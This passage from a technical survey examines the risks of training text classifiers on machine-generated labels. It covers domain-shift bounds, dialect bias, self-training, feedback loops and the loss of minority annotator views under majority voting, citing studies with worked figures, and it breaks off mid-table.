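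Concept shift shows up in the joint error. Suppose the help forum and the game chat contain the same messages, and 20% of them are insults that forum members find offensive and players don't. The rater labels every message as forum members would, so its source error is 0. The divergence is also 0 because the texts are the same. But any single classifier has to give each of those insults one label, which is wrong in one of the two places, so the joint error is 0.20. The rater's error in the game chat is also 0.20.

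Collecting more unlabeled messages can't reduce or even reveal this error. A million more from the game chat would only confirm that the texts match. To find $\lambda$, a developer needs to know what players think of the messages.

The definition of $\lambda$ also implies that no classifier of this type can have source and target errors that sum to less than $\lambda$, so the rater's target error is at least $\lambda - \varepsilon_S(g)$. This explains the statement in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) that a source-trained classifier can never be approximately correct in the target domain if the joint error is too large. Under a large concept shift, a rater that imitates its first annotators more faithfully is no more accurate on the new population, and could be less accurate.

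Later work can replace $\lambda$ but still needs similar information. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that $\lambda$ appears because the proof uses $g^*$. If the proof uses the two populations' labeling rules instead, the term becomes the error that one population's rule makes in the other domain, which is again 0.20 in the example. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues survey contain a term that can't be estimated from the available data. The survey also lists several impossibility results for learners that have only unlabeled target text, including some that assume people's rule doesn't change.

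A modern rater such as a large language model can easily tell a game chat from a help forum by vocabulary alone. The half-divergence $\tfrac12 D$ is then close to its maximum of 1, and the bound guarantees nothing, since no error rate can exceed 1. The joint error might still be small, because a flexible model could apply one rule to forum messages and another to game messages, but a rater trained only on the forum has had no opportunity to learn the second rule. A large bound doesn't mean the rater will fail, and many raters work well on texts that are easy to tell apart from their training data.

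Human labels from the target domain help. Ben-David and colleagues also analyze training on a mixture in which target labels have weight $\alpha$ and source labels have weight $1-\alpha$. The gap between the weighted error and the target error is at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 D + \lambda)$, so giving target labels half the weight halves this bound compared with using source labels alone. If there are few target labels, though, giving them more weight increases random error.

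### The two dialects in a new mix

The rater from the previous section needs no concept shift to get worse. Its false-alarm rates of 5% in the standard dialect and 35% in the minority dialect averaged 8% in the source domain, where the minority dialect made up 10% of harmless comments. On a site where the minority dialect makes up 60% of them, the same two rates give

$$0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.35 = 0.23$$

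The rate has almost tripled, although the rater treats each comment exactly as it did before. The bias already existed in the source domain, but it barely affected the overall error rate there because few comments triggered it.

The 15-point rise is the 50-point change in the dialect mix times the 30-point difference between the dialects' false-alarm rates. The divergence in the bound covers only the change in the mix. If the mix changed by the same amount among all comments, including offensive ones, $\tfrac12 D$ would be at least 0.50 for any type of classifier that can recognize the dialects, because the bound has to allow for a rater that is always right in one dialect and always wrong in the other. A developer can measure the dialect mix without any labels, but needs human labels to learn whether the rater treats the dialects differently. The shift can also be harmless. On a site with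 no minority-dialect comments, the false-alarm rate would drop to 5%.

A correction that the developer worked out in the source domain doesn't carry over to the new domain. If the developer keeps the old pooled rate of 0.08, the student flags minority comments that more than 25% of people find offensive. Updating the pooled rate to 0.23 raises the corrected cutoff on the machine labels to 0.565, and the student then flags minority comments above 39% and standard comments above 61%. This is better for speakers of the minority dialect, but the two groups still face different standards.

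### Labels that pile up on some classes

The dialect example assumes that the rater's flip rates stay fixed within each group of texts. In *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Wang and Long (2021) studied machine labels when the inputs are unfamiliar. Using VisDA-2017, a collection of images in twelve classes, they trained a model on computer-rendered objects and had it label real photographs. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on other real photographs.

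The model trained on photographs gave each class about the right number of labels. The model trained on rendered objects hardly used four of the twelve classes, although each class had 1,000 photographs. Most of its errors were therefore systematic, and the previous section showed that such errors do lasting harm to a student model.

The team then followed standard self-training, in which a model labels the target images, trains on those pseudo-labels together with the original human labels, and repeats. They measured the distance between the class shares in the pseudo-labels, $c'_i$, and the true shares, $c_i$:

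$$d_{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_i |c_i - c'_i|$$

This distance stayed near 0.26 throughout training, even as the share of wrong labels kept falling. That share can't be lower than the distance. If a class makes up 8% of the photographs but only 1% of the labels, then at least 7% of the photographs belong to that class and have some other label. Summing these shortfalls over all the underused classes gives $d_{TV}$. With a distance of 0.26, at least 26% of the labels are wrong, so accuracy can't exceed 74% however long training goes on.

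The same floor applies to the two dialects. If 10% of comments on the new site are offensive, the rater flags about 30%, so the distance is 0.20. The actual error rate is 0.22. The distance leaves out errors that cancel out, so it would be zero for a rater that wrongly flagged as many comments as it missed.

Developers often try to avoid bad labels by keeping only those the rater is confident about. Liu, Wang and Long measured how often a randomly chosen correct label had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It did 89% of the time without domain shift and 78% with it, compared with 50% by chance. So confidence still carries some information in the new domain, but a threshold that worked in the source domain lets through more errors.

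Their remedy, cycle self-training, trains a second classifier on the target pseudo-labels alone and checks it against the human labels from the source domain. Training then adjusts the features both classifiers share so that the second one does well on that check. This cut the distance to 0.12 and raised accuracy to 77.5%, compared with 64.9% for FixMatch, a standard self-training method. The gains on text were smaller because a model without any adaptation was already accurate. On Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, where people mean much the same thing by a positive review of any product, that model averaged 89.2% accuracy and cycle self-training reached 91.5%.

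This check could be counterproductive for annotator bias because it favors pseudo-labels that agree with the source labels. If the first annotators were too strict about a dialect, the check would tend to favor pseudo-labels that are also too strict.

Joo and Klabjan (2024) observe in *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less well under shift, but ranking labels by confidence remains useful. Their method compares each prediction's confidence with the recent average rather than a fixed threshold. It then blends the model's current label with its earlier predictions that passed this test. In their experiments, this improved self-training by 8% under domain shifts and 16% on corrupted images.

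Combined earlier predictions provably become more reliable as confident predictions accumulate, if those predictions are right more than half the time on average. The proof assumes that errors in different rounds are independent. A model that has learned a bias against a dialect violates this assumption, because it makes the same error in every round and its earlier predictions agree with the error. The theory also assumes there is no concept shift.

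### Reaching the new domain in small steps

If a large jump to a new domain causes trouble, a developer could try to get there gradually. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) tested this on a model that classified gender in American high school portraits. They had human labels for the oldest 2,000 photographs (1905–1935), no labels for the next 14,000, and a test set of 2,000 from 1969 to 1973. Gradual self-training uses a model trained on the human labels to label photographs from the next period, trains a new model on those pseudo-labels, uses that model to label the following period, and so on.

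The original model was 98% accurate on other photographs from its own period and 75% accurate on the latest ones. Self-training directly on the latest photographs raised accuracy on them to 77%, and self-training through the years in order raised it to 84%.

The theory requires each step from one domain to the next to be small. A step is measured by pairing every example in one domain with an example of the same class in the next, so that the longest distance within any pair is as short as possible. That longest distance, $\rho$, must be smaller than the classifier's margin, the gap it is trained to keep between its decision boundary and the examples. An example that was on the right side by the full margin then can't cross the boundary in a single step. The theory also assumes that class proportions stay constant and that a good linear classifier exists for every domain along the way.

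Let $\alpha_0$ be the first model's loss on the source domain, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $s$ be the step size as a fraction of the margin. With unlimited unlabeled examples, the loss after $T$ steps is at most

$$\left(\frac{2}{1-s}\right)^{T+1} \alpha_0$$

The factor in brackets is always at least 2, so the bound more than doubles at every step. If each step shifts the domain by a fifth of the margin, the factor is 2.5. A model that starts with a loss of 0.01 could then reach 0.39 after three steps and 0.98 after four, and from the fifth step on the bound is uninformative. Kumar and colleagues construct domains in which the loss does grow exponentially until it reaches 0.5, even with unlimited unlabeled examples, so the growth is not just a weakness of the proof. If the domain doesn't change, each round of self-training adds at most $\alpha_0$ to the loss. The portrait results show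 that self-training can do much better in practice than in the worst case.

One of their experiments bears directly on the two dialects. When the team rotated handwritten digits step by step up to 60 degrees, gradual self-training reached 88% accuracy, against 33% for a direct jump. They then made each intermediate step a mix of nearly upright digits and digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, with 5% more of the rotated ones each time. Although the mix changed slowly, every rotated digit was as unfamiliar as before, and accuracy was 33.5%, no better than a direct jump.

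Raising the share of minority-dialect comments from 10% to 60% in ten small steps is the same kind of change. By this theory, a slow rollout would protect the minority dialect only if there were intermediate texts, such as comments by people who mix the two dialects, and the rater labeled those correctly.

Soft labels made gradual self-training less accurate, with 44% accuracy on the rotating digits compared with 84% for hard labels. A student trained on the old model's exact probabilities can fit them by reproducing that model, so training doesn't force it to adapt. These soft labels recorded a model's confidence, not the share of human annotators who chose each label, so the result is not an argument against storing human disagreement.

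### Which groups gain from machine labels

Average accuracy can improve while accuracy on some groups of texts falls. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) studies the case where a developer trains a rater on a few human labels, uses it to label a much larger set, and trains a student on both. The extra data benefits groups that the rater labels accurately from the start, because their pseudo-labels are good, but groups it labels inaccurately get bad ones.

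To compare groups, they define a benefit ratio. It divides the accuracy that a group gains from machine labels by the accuracy it would gain if people had labeled everything. A ratio of 1 means that machine labels were as good as human ones, and a negative ratio means that the group would have been better off without them. Comparing upper bounds on the error with and without machine labels, they arrive at a rough prediction:

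$$\text{benefit ratio} \approx 1 - \frac{\eta}{\Delta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels in the group's combined data, and $\Delta$ is how much the extra data reduces the allowance for random error. For a group with 400 human labels and 9,600 machine labels, $\Delta$ is about 0.118 if the bounds hold with 95% probability. The predicted ratio is then 0.59 if the rater's error rate for the group is 5%, and −0.62 if it is 20%. The break-even error rate is about 12%. These figures compare two worst cases, so they are better for ranking groups than for predicting their actual gains.

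The team tested the prediction on Jigsaw comments that mention Asian, Black, Latino or white people, with 400 human labels in total. Five of the eight combinations of identity and toxicity had benefit ratios between 22% and 29%. The other three ratios were negative, at −8% for harmless comments that mention Black people, −14% for harmless comments that mention Latino people and −10% for toxic comments that mention white people. When the team gave all groups equal weight, only one ratio was negative. With equal weight and 800 human labels, all eight were positive, from 4% to 25%. The samples are small, so the ratio for any one group is uncertain, but the spread between groups narrowed as the theory predicts.

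This analysis has no domain shift, since the human-labeled and machine-labeled texts come from the same source. A shift toward text the rater labels poorly would raise $\eta$ for the groups that already gain least. The analysis also treats the human labels as correct. If the first annotators flagged a dialect too often and the rater learned to do the same, its measured accuracy for that dialect would be high. The group would appear to be one of those that benefit, while the machine labels spread the annotators' bias to thousands more comments.

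### Repeated rounds of relabeling

Many developers relabel more than once, with each student becoming the rater for the next round. Whether a small distortion then grows without limit depends on how many new human labels the developer adds. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a bound on this distortion for a developer who starts with only human labels. Each round, the developer adds $m$ new human labels and $k$ labels from the latest model, keeps all the old data, and trains a new model on everything.

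Choose a measure of bias, such as the share of comments labeled offensive. Suppose that whenever a model trains on some dataset, the share it flags differs from the share in that dataset by at most $d$. Let $b_t$ be the largest possible difference between the dataset in round $t$ and the original human labels, and $n_t$ the size of that dataset. The old data has a difference of at most $b_{t-1}$, the new human labels have none, and the new machine labels have at most $b_{t-1} + d$. Weighting each part by its size gives

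$$b_t = \frac{n_{t-1}}{n_t}\, b_{t-1} + \frac{k}{n_t}\,(b_{t-1} + d) = \left(1 - \frac{m}{n_t}\right) b_{t-1} + \frac{k}{n_t}\, d$$

The human labels pull the difference down by $m b_{t-1}/n_t$, and the machine labels push it up by $k d/n_t$. These balance when $b = (k/m)\,d$. Since $b_0 = 0$, the difference starts below this value and can never pass it. The latest model can add another $d$ of its own, so its total bias relative to the human labels is at most

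$$\frac{k}{m}\,d + d = \frac{m+k}{m}\,d$$

With 1,000 human labels and 9,000 machine labels per round, and $d = 0.01$, the limit is $10 \times 0.01 = 0.10$. If people call 20% of comments offensive, the model could end up flagging at most 30%, however many rounds there are. With 5,000 labels of each kind, the limit is 0.02, and with no new human labels there is no limit.

The allowed increase can approach that limit very slowly because the old data stays in the collection. If the developer in this example starts with 10,000 human labels, the formula allows an increase of 0.027 after ten rounds and 0.041 after a hundred. If each round's data replaced the old data, the limit would be the same, but the formula would allow an increase of 0.069 after ten rounds.

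The result depends on several assumptions. The texts must come from the same distribution in every round, so the result doesn't cover a rater that moves to a new domain. The new human labels must follow the same distribution as the original ones. The value of $d$ must hold for any way of labeling these texts and must not grow with the dataset. Taori and Hashimoto also treat each round's dataset as a fresh draw in their proof. Above all, the bound measures drift from the human labels. If the first annotators flagged a dialect too often and the new ones do the same, that bias counts as zero drift, and the fresh labels preserve it.

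The size of $d$ depends partly on how the model turns probabilities into labels. In an example from the paper, two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the photographs distinguishes them. A model that always picks the likelier label labels everyone a nurse, so $d$ is one third. If the model instead picks labels at random in proportion to their probabilities, it keeps the original shares and $d$ is close to zero. Always picking the likeliest label has the same effect when a model relabels comments that people disagree about.

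The experiments cover both extremes. On a set of images in which half were dogs, the share that the model labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds with 80% machine labels, and by 0.3 points with 50%. Overall accuracy improved in both cases. Another experiment used photographs of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the people were labeled female. The first model already predicted female for 90%, so $d$ was about 0.20, and with 80% machine labels the bound exceeded the possible maximum. After 16 rounds, the model predicted female for 97%.

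In a third test, GPT-2 completed sentences and then trained on its own completions. When it searched for the most likely text, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds, more than the bound allowed. The team had estimated $d$ from the first model alone, which can give too low a value. When GPT-2 sampled at random instead, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

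## Comparisons of machine labels with the answers of individual annotators

So far, a human label has meant the answer of one person drawn at random from the relevant population. Most datasets instead store one label per text, usually chosen by vote, and a rater usually outputs one label per text too. Either step can remove a view that many people hold.

### How a minority view disappears

Suppose one group makes up 20% of annotators and flags a certain kind of text 90% of the time, while everyone else flags it 20% of the time. The share of flags among all answers is then

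$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.34$$

If five randomly chosen annotators vote on each text, the majority flags about 22% of these texts, and with 25 annotators it flags about 5%. Matching every panel to the population doesn't help either. If each panel of five has exactly one member of the group, the majority flags about 17%, because that person needs two others to agree.

The five-person votes flag 22% of such texts. If the wording doesn't indicate which ones, a rater that learns from these votes and outputs the most likely label flags none of them. Training on all the individual answers gives the same result, because only 34% of those answers are flags. The student then learns from only "harmless" labels for these texts, although a fifth of the annotators almost always objected to them.

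By the standard of the previous two sections, this outcome is correct because most people would answer "harmless". A developer who wants one rule for everybody may accept it, but it loses the information about whether some readers will object, which other developers want to know.

### How one annotator's habits can take over

The same rule of outputting the likeliest label can also turn one annotator's habit into the label for every disputed text in a corpus. Suppose eleven people label a dataset, with one label per text. One of them works much faster than the others, labels 60% of the texts, and flags disputed ones 90% of the time. The other ten label the rest and flag disputed texts 20% of the time. Flags then make up 62% of the labels on disputed texts, so a rater that outputs the likeliest label flags all of them. If each annotator had counted equally, the share would have been 26%.

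Workloads are sometimes uneven, as in the OpenBookQA data that Geva and colleagues studied. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, reports that personality also matters, as more agreeable people tend to give more lenient ratings. But none of the studies below tests whether a machine rater spreads one prolific annotator's habits to new texts, so the only support for this risk is the arithmetic and Geva and colleagues' indirect evidence.

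### An early comparison, in two stages

*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) compares machine labels with individual human answers, using models that are now several generations old. It uses four datasets that keep each annotator's answer. People had rated 1,407 texts for sentiment, 3,129 for offensiveness and 2,755 for hate, and had judged how widely others believe 791 statements about social norms. Three to five people rated each text.

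Five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, labeled the same texts. The team prompted them to give an opinion that would match that of a randomly chosen person from a diverse group. The team ran each model at five settings for the randomness of its output to imitate a panel of annotators.

On all four datasets, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the majority's answers most often and the minority's least often. These two findings largely overlap, since a single label can't match both sides of a split. The scores mean little without a baseline, such as how often another human annotator would match each side. In the opening example, a randomly chosen person would give the majority's answer 66% of the time and the minority's 34%.

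When people disagreed about a text, GPT-3.5 Turbo's five repeated answers usually varied less than theirs. Even when all five were the same, they weren't always the most common answer among people. One tweet, by a 22-year-old joking about being an old lady, got sentiment ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 4 from four people and five ratings of 1 from the model. For a remark that life is hard enough without being gay, one person chose "not offensive" and two chose "maybe", while the model chose "offensive" every time. However, some of the settings allowed very little randomness, so five runs of one model are a poor substitute for five people.

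In the second stage, the team trained a classifier on the machine labels, with a separate output for each simulated annotator. On the sentiment and social-norm data, the classifier's labels were more skewed than the machine labels it had learned from, and some minority answers disappeared. Mathematically, this is expected of any classifier that outputs the most likely label, including one trained on human labels. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can add to the skew in its training labels, but not that machine labels cause more of this than human labels do. The datasets were also small.

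Das and colleagues also examined what GPT-3's judgments depended on, using 5,000 pairs of sentences from which people and GPT-3 had each chosen the more negative one. In one pair, a customer hears a price and writes "I was disappointed", while another warns readers not to try a mango curry. People chose the warning, and GPT-3 chose the sentence with "disappointed". When the emotional vocabulary of two sentences differed clearly, GPT-3's choices followed that vocabulary more closely than people's did. GPT-3 could rely on the same words when labeling text from a new domain.

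### Do machine labels favor some demographic groups?

If machine labels lose minority answers, they might systematically lose those of particular social groups. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested this on two toxicity tasks, one offensiveness task and one task on the politeness of emails. One toxicity set was a sample of Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labeled each text under three different prompts, producing 75,223 labels in total.

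The team compared each machine label with each annotator's answer to the same text. They then estimated how much the chance of a match depended on the annotator's gender, race and education, on the prompt, and on how much annotators disagreed about the text. The Wikipedia data did not include annotators' race.

Annotators' demographics made little difference to how closely the models agreed with them. The team expressed each gap between two groups as a probability, with 0.5 meaning no gap, and all the values fell between 0.46 and 0.55. The direction of the gap also varied by task. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity tasks. Within a task, the gaps mostly had the same direction for all three models, which suggests that they come from the task or its annotators more than from any one model.

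Disagreement among annotators about a text predicted how often the machine label matched individual answers far better than the annotators' demographics did. Part of this is unavoidable, however good the rater. If 34% of people flag a text, a single label can match at most 66% of the answers, and if people split evenly, it can match only half. Brown and colleagues make the same point and add that disputed texts may also be harder to judge.

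### Why the two findings are compatible

Brown and colleagues measured whose answers the machine labels match on average, and they conclude that machine labeling does not substantially under-represent particular groups. Das and colleagues reached a seemingly contradictory result, but they measured whether minority answers survive.

Suppose that in the opening example, strict annotators make up 20% of men and of women, of white and of non-white people, and of people at every level of education. A rater that never flags the disputed texts then agrees with 66% of the answers from each demographic group. Comparing agreement rates across groups shows no gap, even though the rater has removed every flag from those texts.

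Suppose instead that the strict annotators all belong to one demographic group. On the disputed texts, the rater agrees with 10% of that group's answers and 80% of everyone else's, a gap of 70 points. But if those texts make up 5% of the dataset and the rater agrees with both groups equally often on the rest, the overall gap is only 3.5 points. As with the two dialects, the average hides a strong bias that affects only a few texts. Broad categories such as "non-white" can hide more bias, because they combine groups whose views may differ.

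Das and colleagues support their claims of bias about age, gender, politics and religion with selected examples. Brown and colleagues (2025) provide much stronger evidence on demographics because they tested three models on thousands of texts. Their results count against the idea that machine labels generally agree more with white, male or college-educated annotators, though they tested only English texts and older models.

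The traits that most affect annotators' answers may also be ones that datasets seldom record. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators' moral values affect their judgments of offensiveness more than their location or culture does. Political and racial attitudes also correlate with toxicity judgments, including judgments of African American English. By contrast, demographic data often does little to improve models that predict annotators' answers. If values and attitudes matter more than demographics, a dataset that records only gender, race and education can't show which views the machine labels leave out.

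### Newer models on texts that divide people

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models with individual human coders. The three authors, all doctoral students in political science, each labeled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. They didn't discuss difficult cases, and the models received the same instructions as they did. The labels were yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a text concerned taxes or used moral rhetoric, and most were not value labels.

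The models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between coders averaged 0.61 in the seven more reliable tasks, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the coders. In the other seven tasks, agreement between coders averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 against them. The 165 crowdworkers who labeled some of the same texts agreed with the coders less than the models did. Similar averages are not enough to pass the formal tests of whether a model can replace an annotator, which a later section covers.

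The team also held out one coder at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched the held-out coder on 89% of texts when the other two agreed and on 66% when they didn't. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

These results also show how often the models match a majority vote, because when two of three coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third decides the majority. When the coders were divided two to one, the models matched the majority about two thirds of the time and the lone dissenter about one third. The models may behave like extra coders, or they may give the most likely answer every time. In the population of the opening example, a fourth person would match a two-to-one majority 55% of the time, and a rater that always gives the most likely label would match it 66% of the time. Nobody knows how a wider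 population would split on the real texts, so the models' rate is consistent with either explanation.

Using several different models preserves some of the disagreement among coders. In the more reliable tasks, two randomly drawn model labels differed about 8% of the time when all three coders agreed and 25% of the time when they didn't. A developer could therefore use conflicts between models to find texts that people may dispute.

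Much of the disagreement also came from unclear instructions. For one task, the team wrote more explicit rules, and agreement among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models came close to the new human level, while two small ones did worse with the longer instructions. Writing more explicit rules is a good remedy when a researcher has the authority to define the concept. With offensiveness, though, a more detailed rule can raise agreement simply by specifying whose standard annotators should apply.

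### When the machine is stricter than the majority

A rater can lose minority answers without copying the majority. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because each annotator was at least 95% accurate on clear test comments and, on average, they gave the same answer 93% of the time when a comment reappeared in a later batch.

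The study compared GPT-5.6 Terra, which received the annotators' definition of sexism and some labeled examples, with two smaller Arabic models trained on the majority labels. All three were wrong on 30–45% of disputed comments, compared with 9–23% of unanimous ones. Their overall scores were close, but GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained models made opposite errors. The trained models missed 31–56% of the comments that two of the three annotators called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra labeled as sexist 51–59% of the comments that only one annotator had called sexist.

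On those comments, GPT-5.6 Terra matched the dissenter more often than the majority, but it did so by applying its own stricter threshold rather than by preserving a range of views. In the Moroccan set, it agreed with 83–85% of the two stricter annotators' answers and 73% of the most lenient annotator's. The trained models' agreement with the three annotators varied by at most three points.

Much of GPT-5.6 Terra's strictness concerned particular subjects. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that it wrongly labeled sexist and the trained models labeled correctly. Of these, 35 gave advice about religion or modesty, such as telling another woman that the hijab is a duty. All three annotators had labeled 23 of the 35 not sexist. A student model trained on a large collection of Arabic comments relabeled by GPT-5.6 Terra could learn to treat religious advice to women as sexist, although native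 speakers mostly did not. Such an error would depend on the text and favor one label, and in theory errors of this kind do lasting harm.

### Misunderstandings, unclear rules and different values

Losing a minority answer doesn't always mean losing a distinct value. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied why people disagree about safety, using 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. For each annotator, they fitted simple rules that predict the person's "unsafe" labels from the conversation's content, then compared those rules with rules fitted to experts' labels.

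Some annotators misunderstood the task and called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the instructions were to judge the chatbot's reply. Majority voting correctly removes such answers. In other cases, some annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly question about a harmful topic, and the instructions didn't make clear whether such replies were safe.

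Other differences looked more like differences in values. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before bringing up Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The team compared each demographic group's rules with the overall majority's, and most groups had rules that picked out conversations they found unsafe but the majority found safe. A model trained on the majority labels would have no examples of those objections.

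Such findings can be consistent with Brown and colleagues' small average gaps, because the differences appear in particular conversations. But the rules are approximations, and similar rules correctly predicted only 71–83% of the verdicts in labels from five language models. Each group's label was also its majority choice, which leaves out disagreement within the group.

The method's rules can also mark a conversation as unsafe but never as safe, so they can't represent a group's view that some feature makes a reply acceptable. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, which could only increase the number of flags. This would not help speakers of a minority dialect that a rater already flags too often.

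Some developers try to get different views from a model by assigning it an identity. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested how such instructions change labels. They collected 5,000 Bangla comments, 1,000 each on gender, religion, entertainment, politics and geopolitics, and took the majority vote of three graduate students as the correct label. Seventeen models, most from 2024 or earlier, labeled the comments with prompts that gave them identities such as "female" or "journalist".

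Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that it was a journalist, rather than not a journalist, changed its labels for 31.45% of comments. Switching between "female" and "not female" changed 0.86% for Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model. Hasan and colleagues treat any such change as bias, but if journalists really do judge comments differently, a change might be an accurate prediction. Checking this would require the answers of real journalists, and the study had only the three students' majority vote. The models matched even that vote poorly, partly because the six labels, including "offensive", "harmful" and "harassment", overlap.

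### What soft labels and per-annotator models recover

If voting removes information, a developer can keep the individual answers and train on them. In the opening example, a model trained on soft labels would predict 0.34 instead of "harmless". But it would also predict 0.34 if every annotator flagged such texts 34% of the time, so a soft label shows how much people disagree but not who disagrees. If the developer later turns every score below 0.5 into "harmless", the amount of disagreement is lost too.

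A per-annotator model keeps track of which person gave which answer. Usually, all annotators share one network that reads the text, and each has a separate output that learns only from that person's labels. For the disputed texts, the outputs for the strict group would be near 0.9 and the others near 0.2. Averaging them gives 0.34 again, so the benefit depends on how the developer uses the separate outputs. Jury learning, a related method, lets the developer choose a panel of annotators. With one member of the strict group among five jurors, the majority flags about 17% of these texts, and with three members, about 82%.

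Separate outputs also reduce the prolific annotator's influence. Averaging the eleven people's outputs weights each person equally, which lowers the predicted share from 62% to 26%. But each output needs enough labels to learn from, so people who labeled only a few texts may not get their own. Xu and Jurgens describe models that instead represent each annotator as a list of numbers, which works for thousands of people with few labels each. They find that the methods that work best let annotators differ but also share information between them.

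*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares the approaches on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on almost half of the training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Annotators also highlighted the words behind their choice. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed over hateful versus offensive, the highlights overlapped by more than half, which suggests that both people relied on the same evidence but had different thresholds for hate speech.

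The team trained three versions of BERT on the human labels and scored them against the majority vote.

| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence in wrong answers on hateful-or-offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotator outputs, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

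Neither method was better at predicting the majority's verdict on disputed posts, but the models trained on disagreement were less confident in their wrong answers. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that neither method solves the problem and that developers should change how they collect labels. The results support a narrower conclusion, because predicting the majority's verdict was never the main reason to use these methods. When people split two to one on a post, a model that represents the split well may still get the majority's verdict wrong. Averaging the per-annotator model's separate outputs also removed much of what it had learned about individuals, as the team acknowledges.

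A rater with lower confidence could still help a developer decide which labels to check. The Arabic study tested this use more directly by measuring how far a model's predicted share of "sexist" votes was from the real share. For the two trained models, soft labels brought predictions closer to the real share on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further from it on unanimous comments in six. Soft labels had mostly made the models less certain about all comments. Giving the models a separate output for each annotator produced the closest predictions on average and barely changed how well they predicted the majority vote.

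The team got a similar benefit with GPT-5.6 Terra by asking it how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist. The average distance from the real vote fell from 0.467 to 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the model's agreement with the majority improved slightly. A developer who relabels with a prompted model can therefore store the predicted share of annotators who would apply a label to each text with little extra work, though the prediction may still be wrong about which texts people dispute.

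None of the models could reliably identify the texts that annotators disagreed about. Given one disputed and one unanimous comment, the trained Arabic models were less certain about the disputed one 58–67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 59–60% for a simple model based on word counts and 54–62% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Developers still need several people to label the same texts to find out where they disagree.

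## Experiments that train classifiers on machine labels

Researchers run training experiments to find out what a classifier learns from machine labels, because comparing those labels with people's answers doesn't show this. They take texts that people have already labeled, have a model label the same texts again, and train two identical classifiers, one on each set of labels. Then they test both classifiers on texts that neither has seen. Since the classifiers and training texts are the same, any difference in the results comes from the labels or from random variation between training runs, which repeated runs can average out.

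A fair test is harder to arrange because the test labels usually come from the same annotators as the human training labels. The student trained on human labels has learned those annotators' habits, which raise its score. Where a machine label is better than the human one, the test counts it as an error. If the rater and the annotators share a bias, the test can't detect it, because both students and the test labels have it. Researchers can test on text from another source, but such text often has no labels, or labels that follow different rules. The design also can't show where the rater's errors came from.

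### Dialect bias in students of human annotators

The best-studied bias in such labels concerns African American English, a dialect common among but not limited to African Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a model built from geotagged tweets and census data. The more a tweet's words resembled African American English, the more often crowdworkers had labeled it "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

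The team then trained a classifier on each collection. Among held-out tweets that the annotators had not called offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second classifier's false-alarm rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. These are errors by the annotators' own standard, so the classifiers did more than repeat their training labels.

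On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for those in white-aligned English. For tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the gap is evidence of bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, which Sap and colleagues say they assume.

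Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a similar test with five datasets and a simple classifier based on short word sequences. The table shows how often each classifier gave a negative label to tweets by users who mostly write in each dialect.

| Who labeled the training tweets | Label | African American English | Standard American English | Ratio |
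|---|---|---|---|---|
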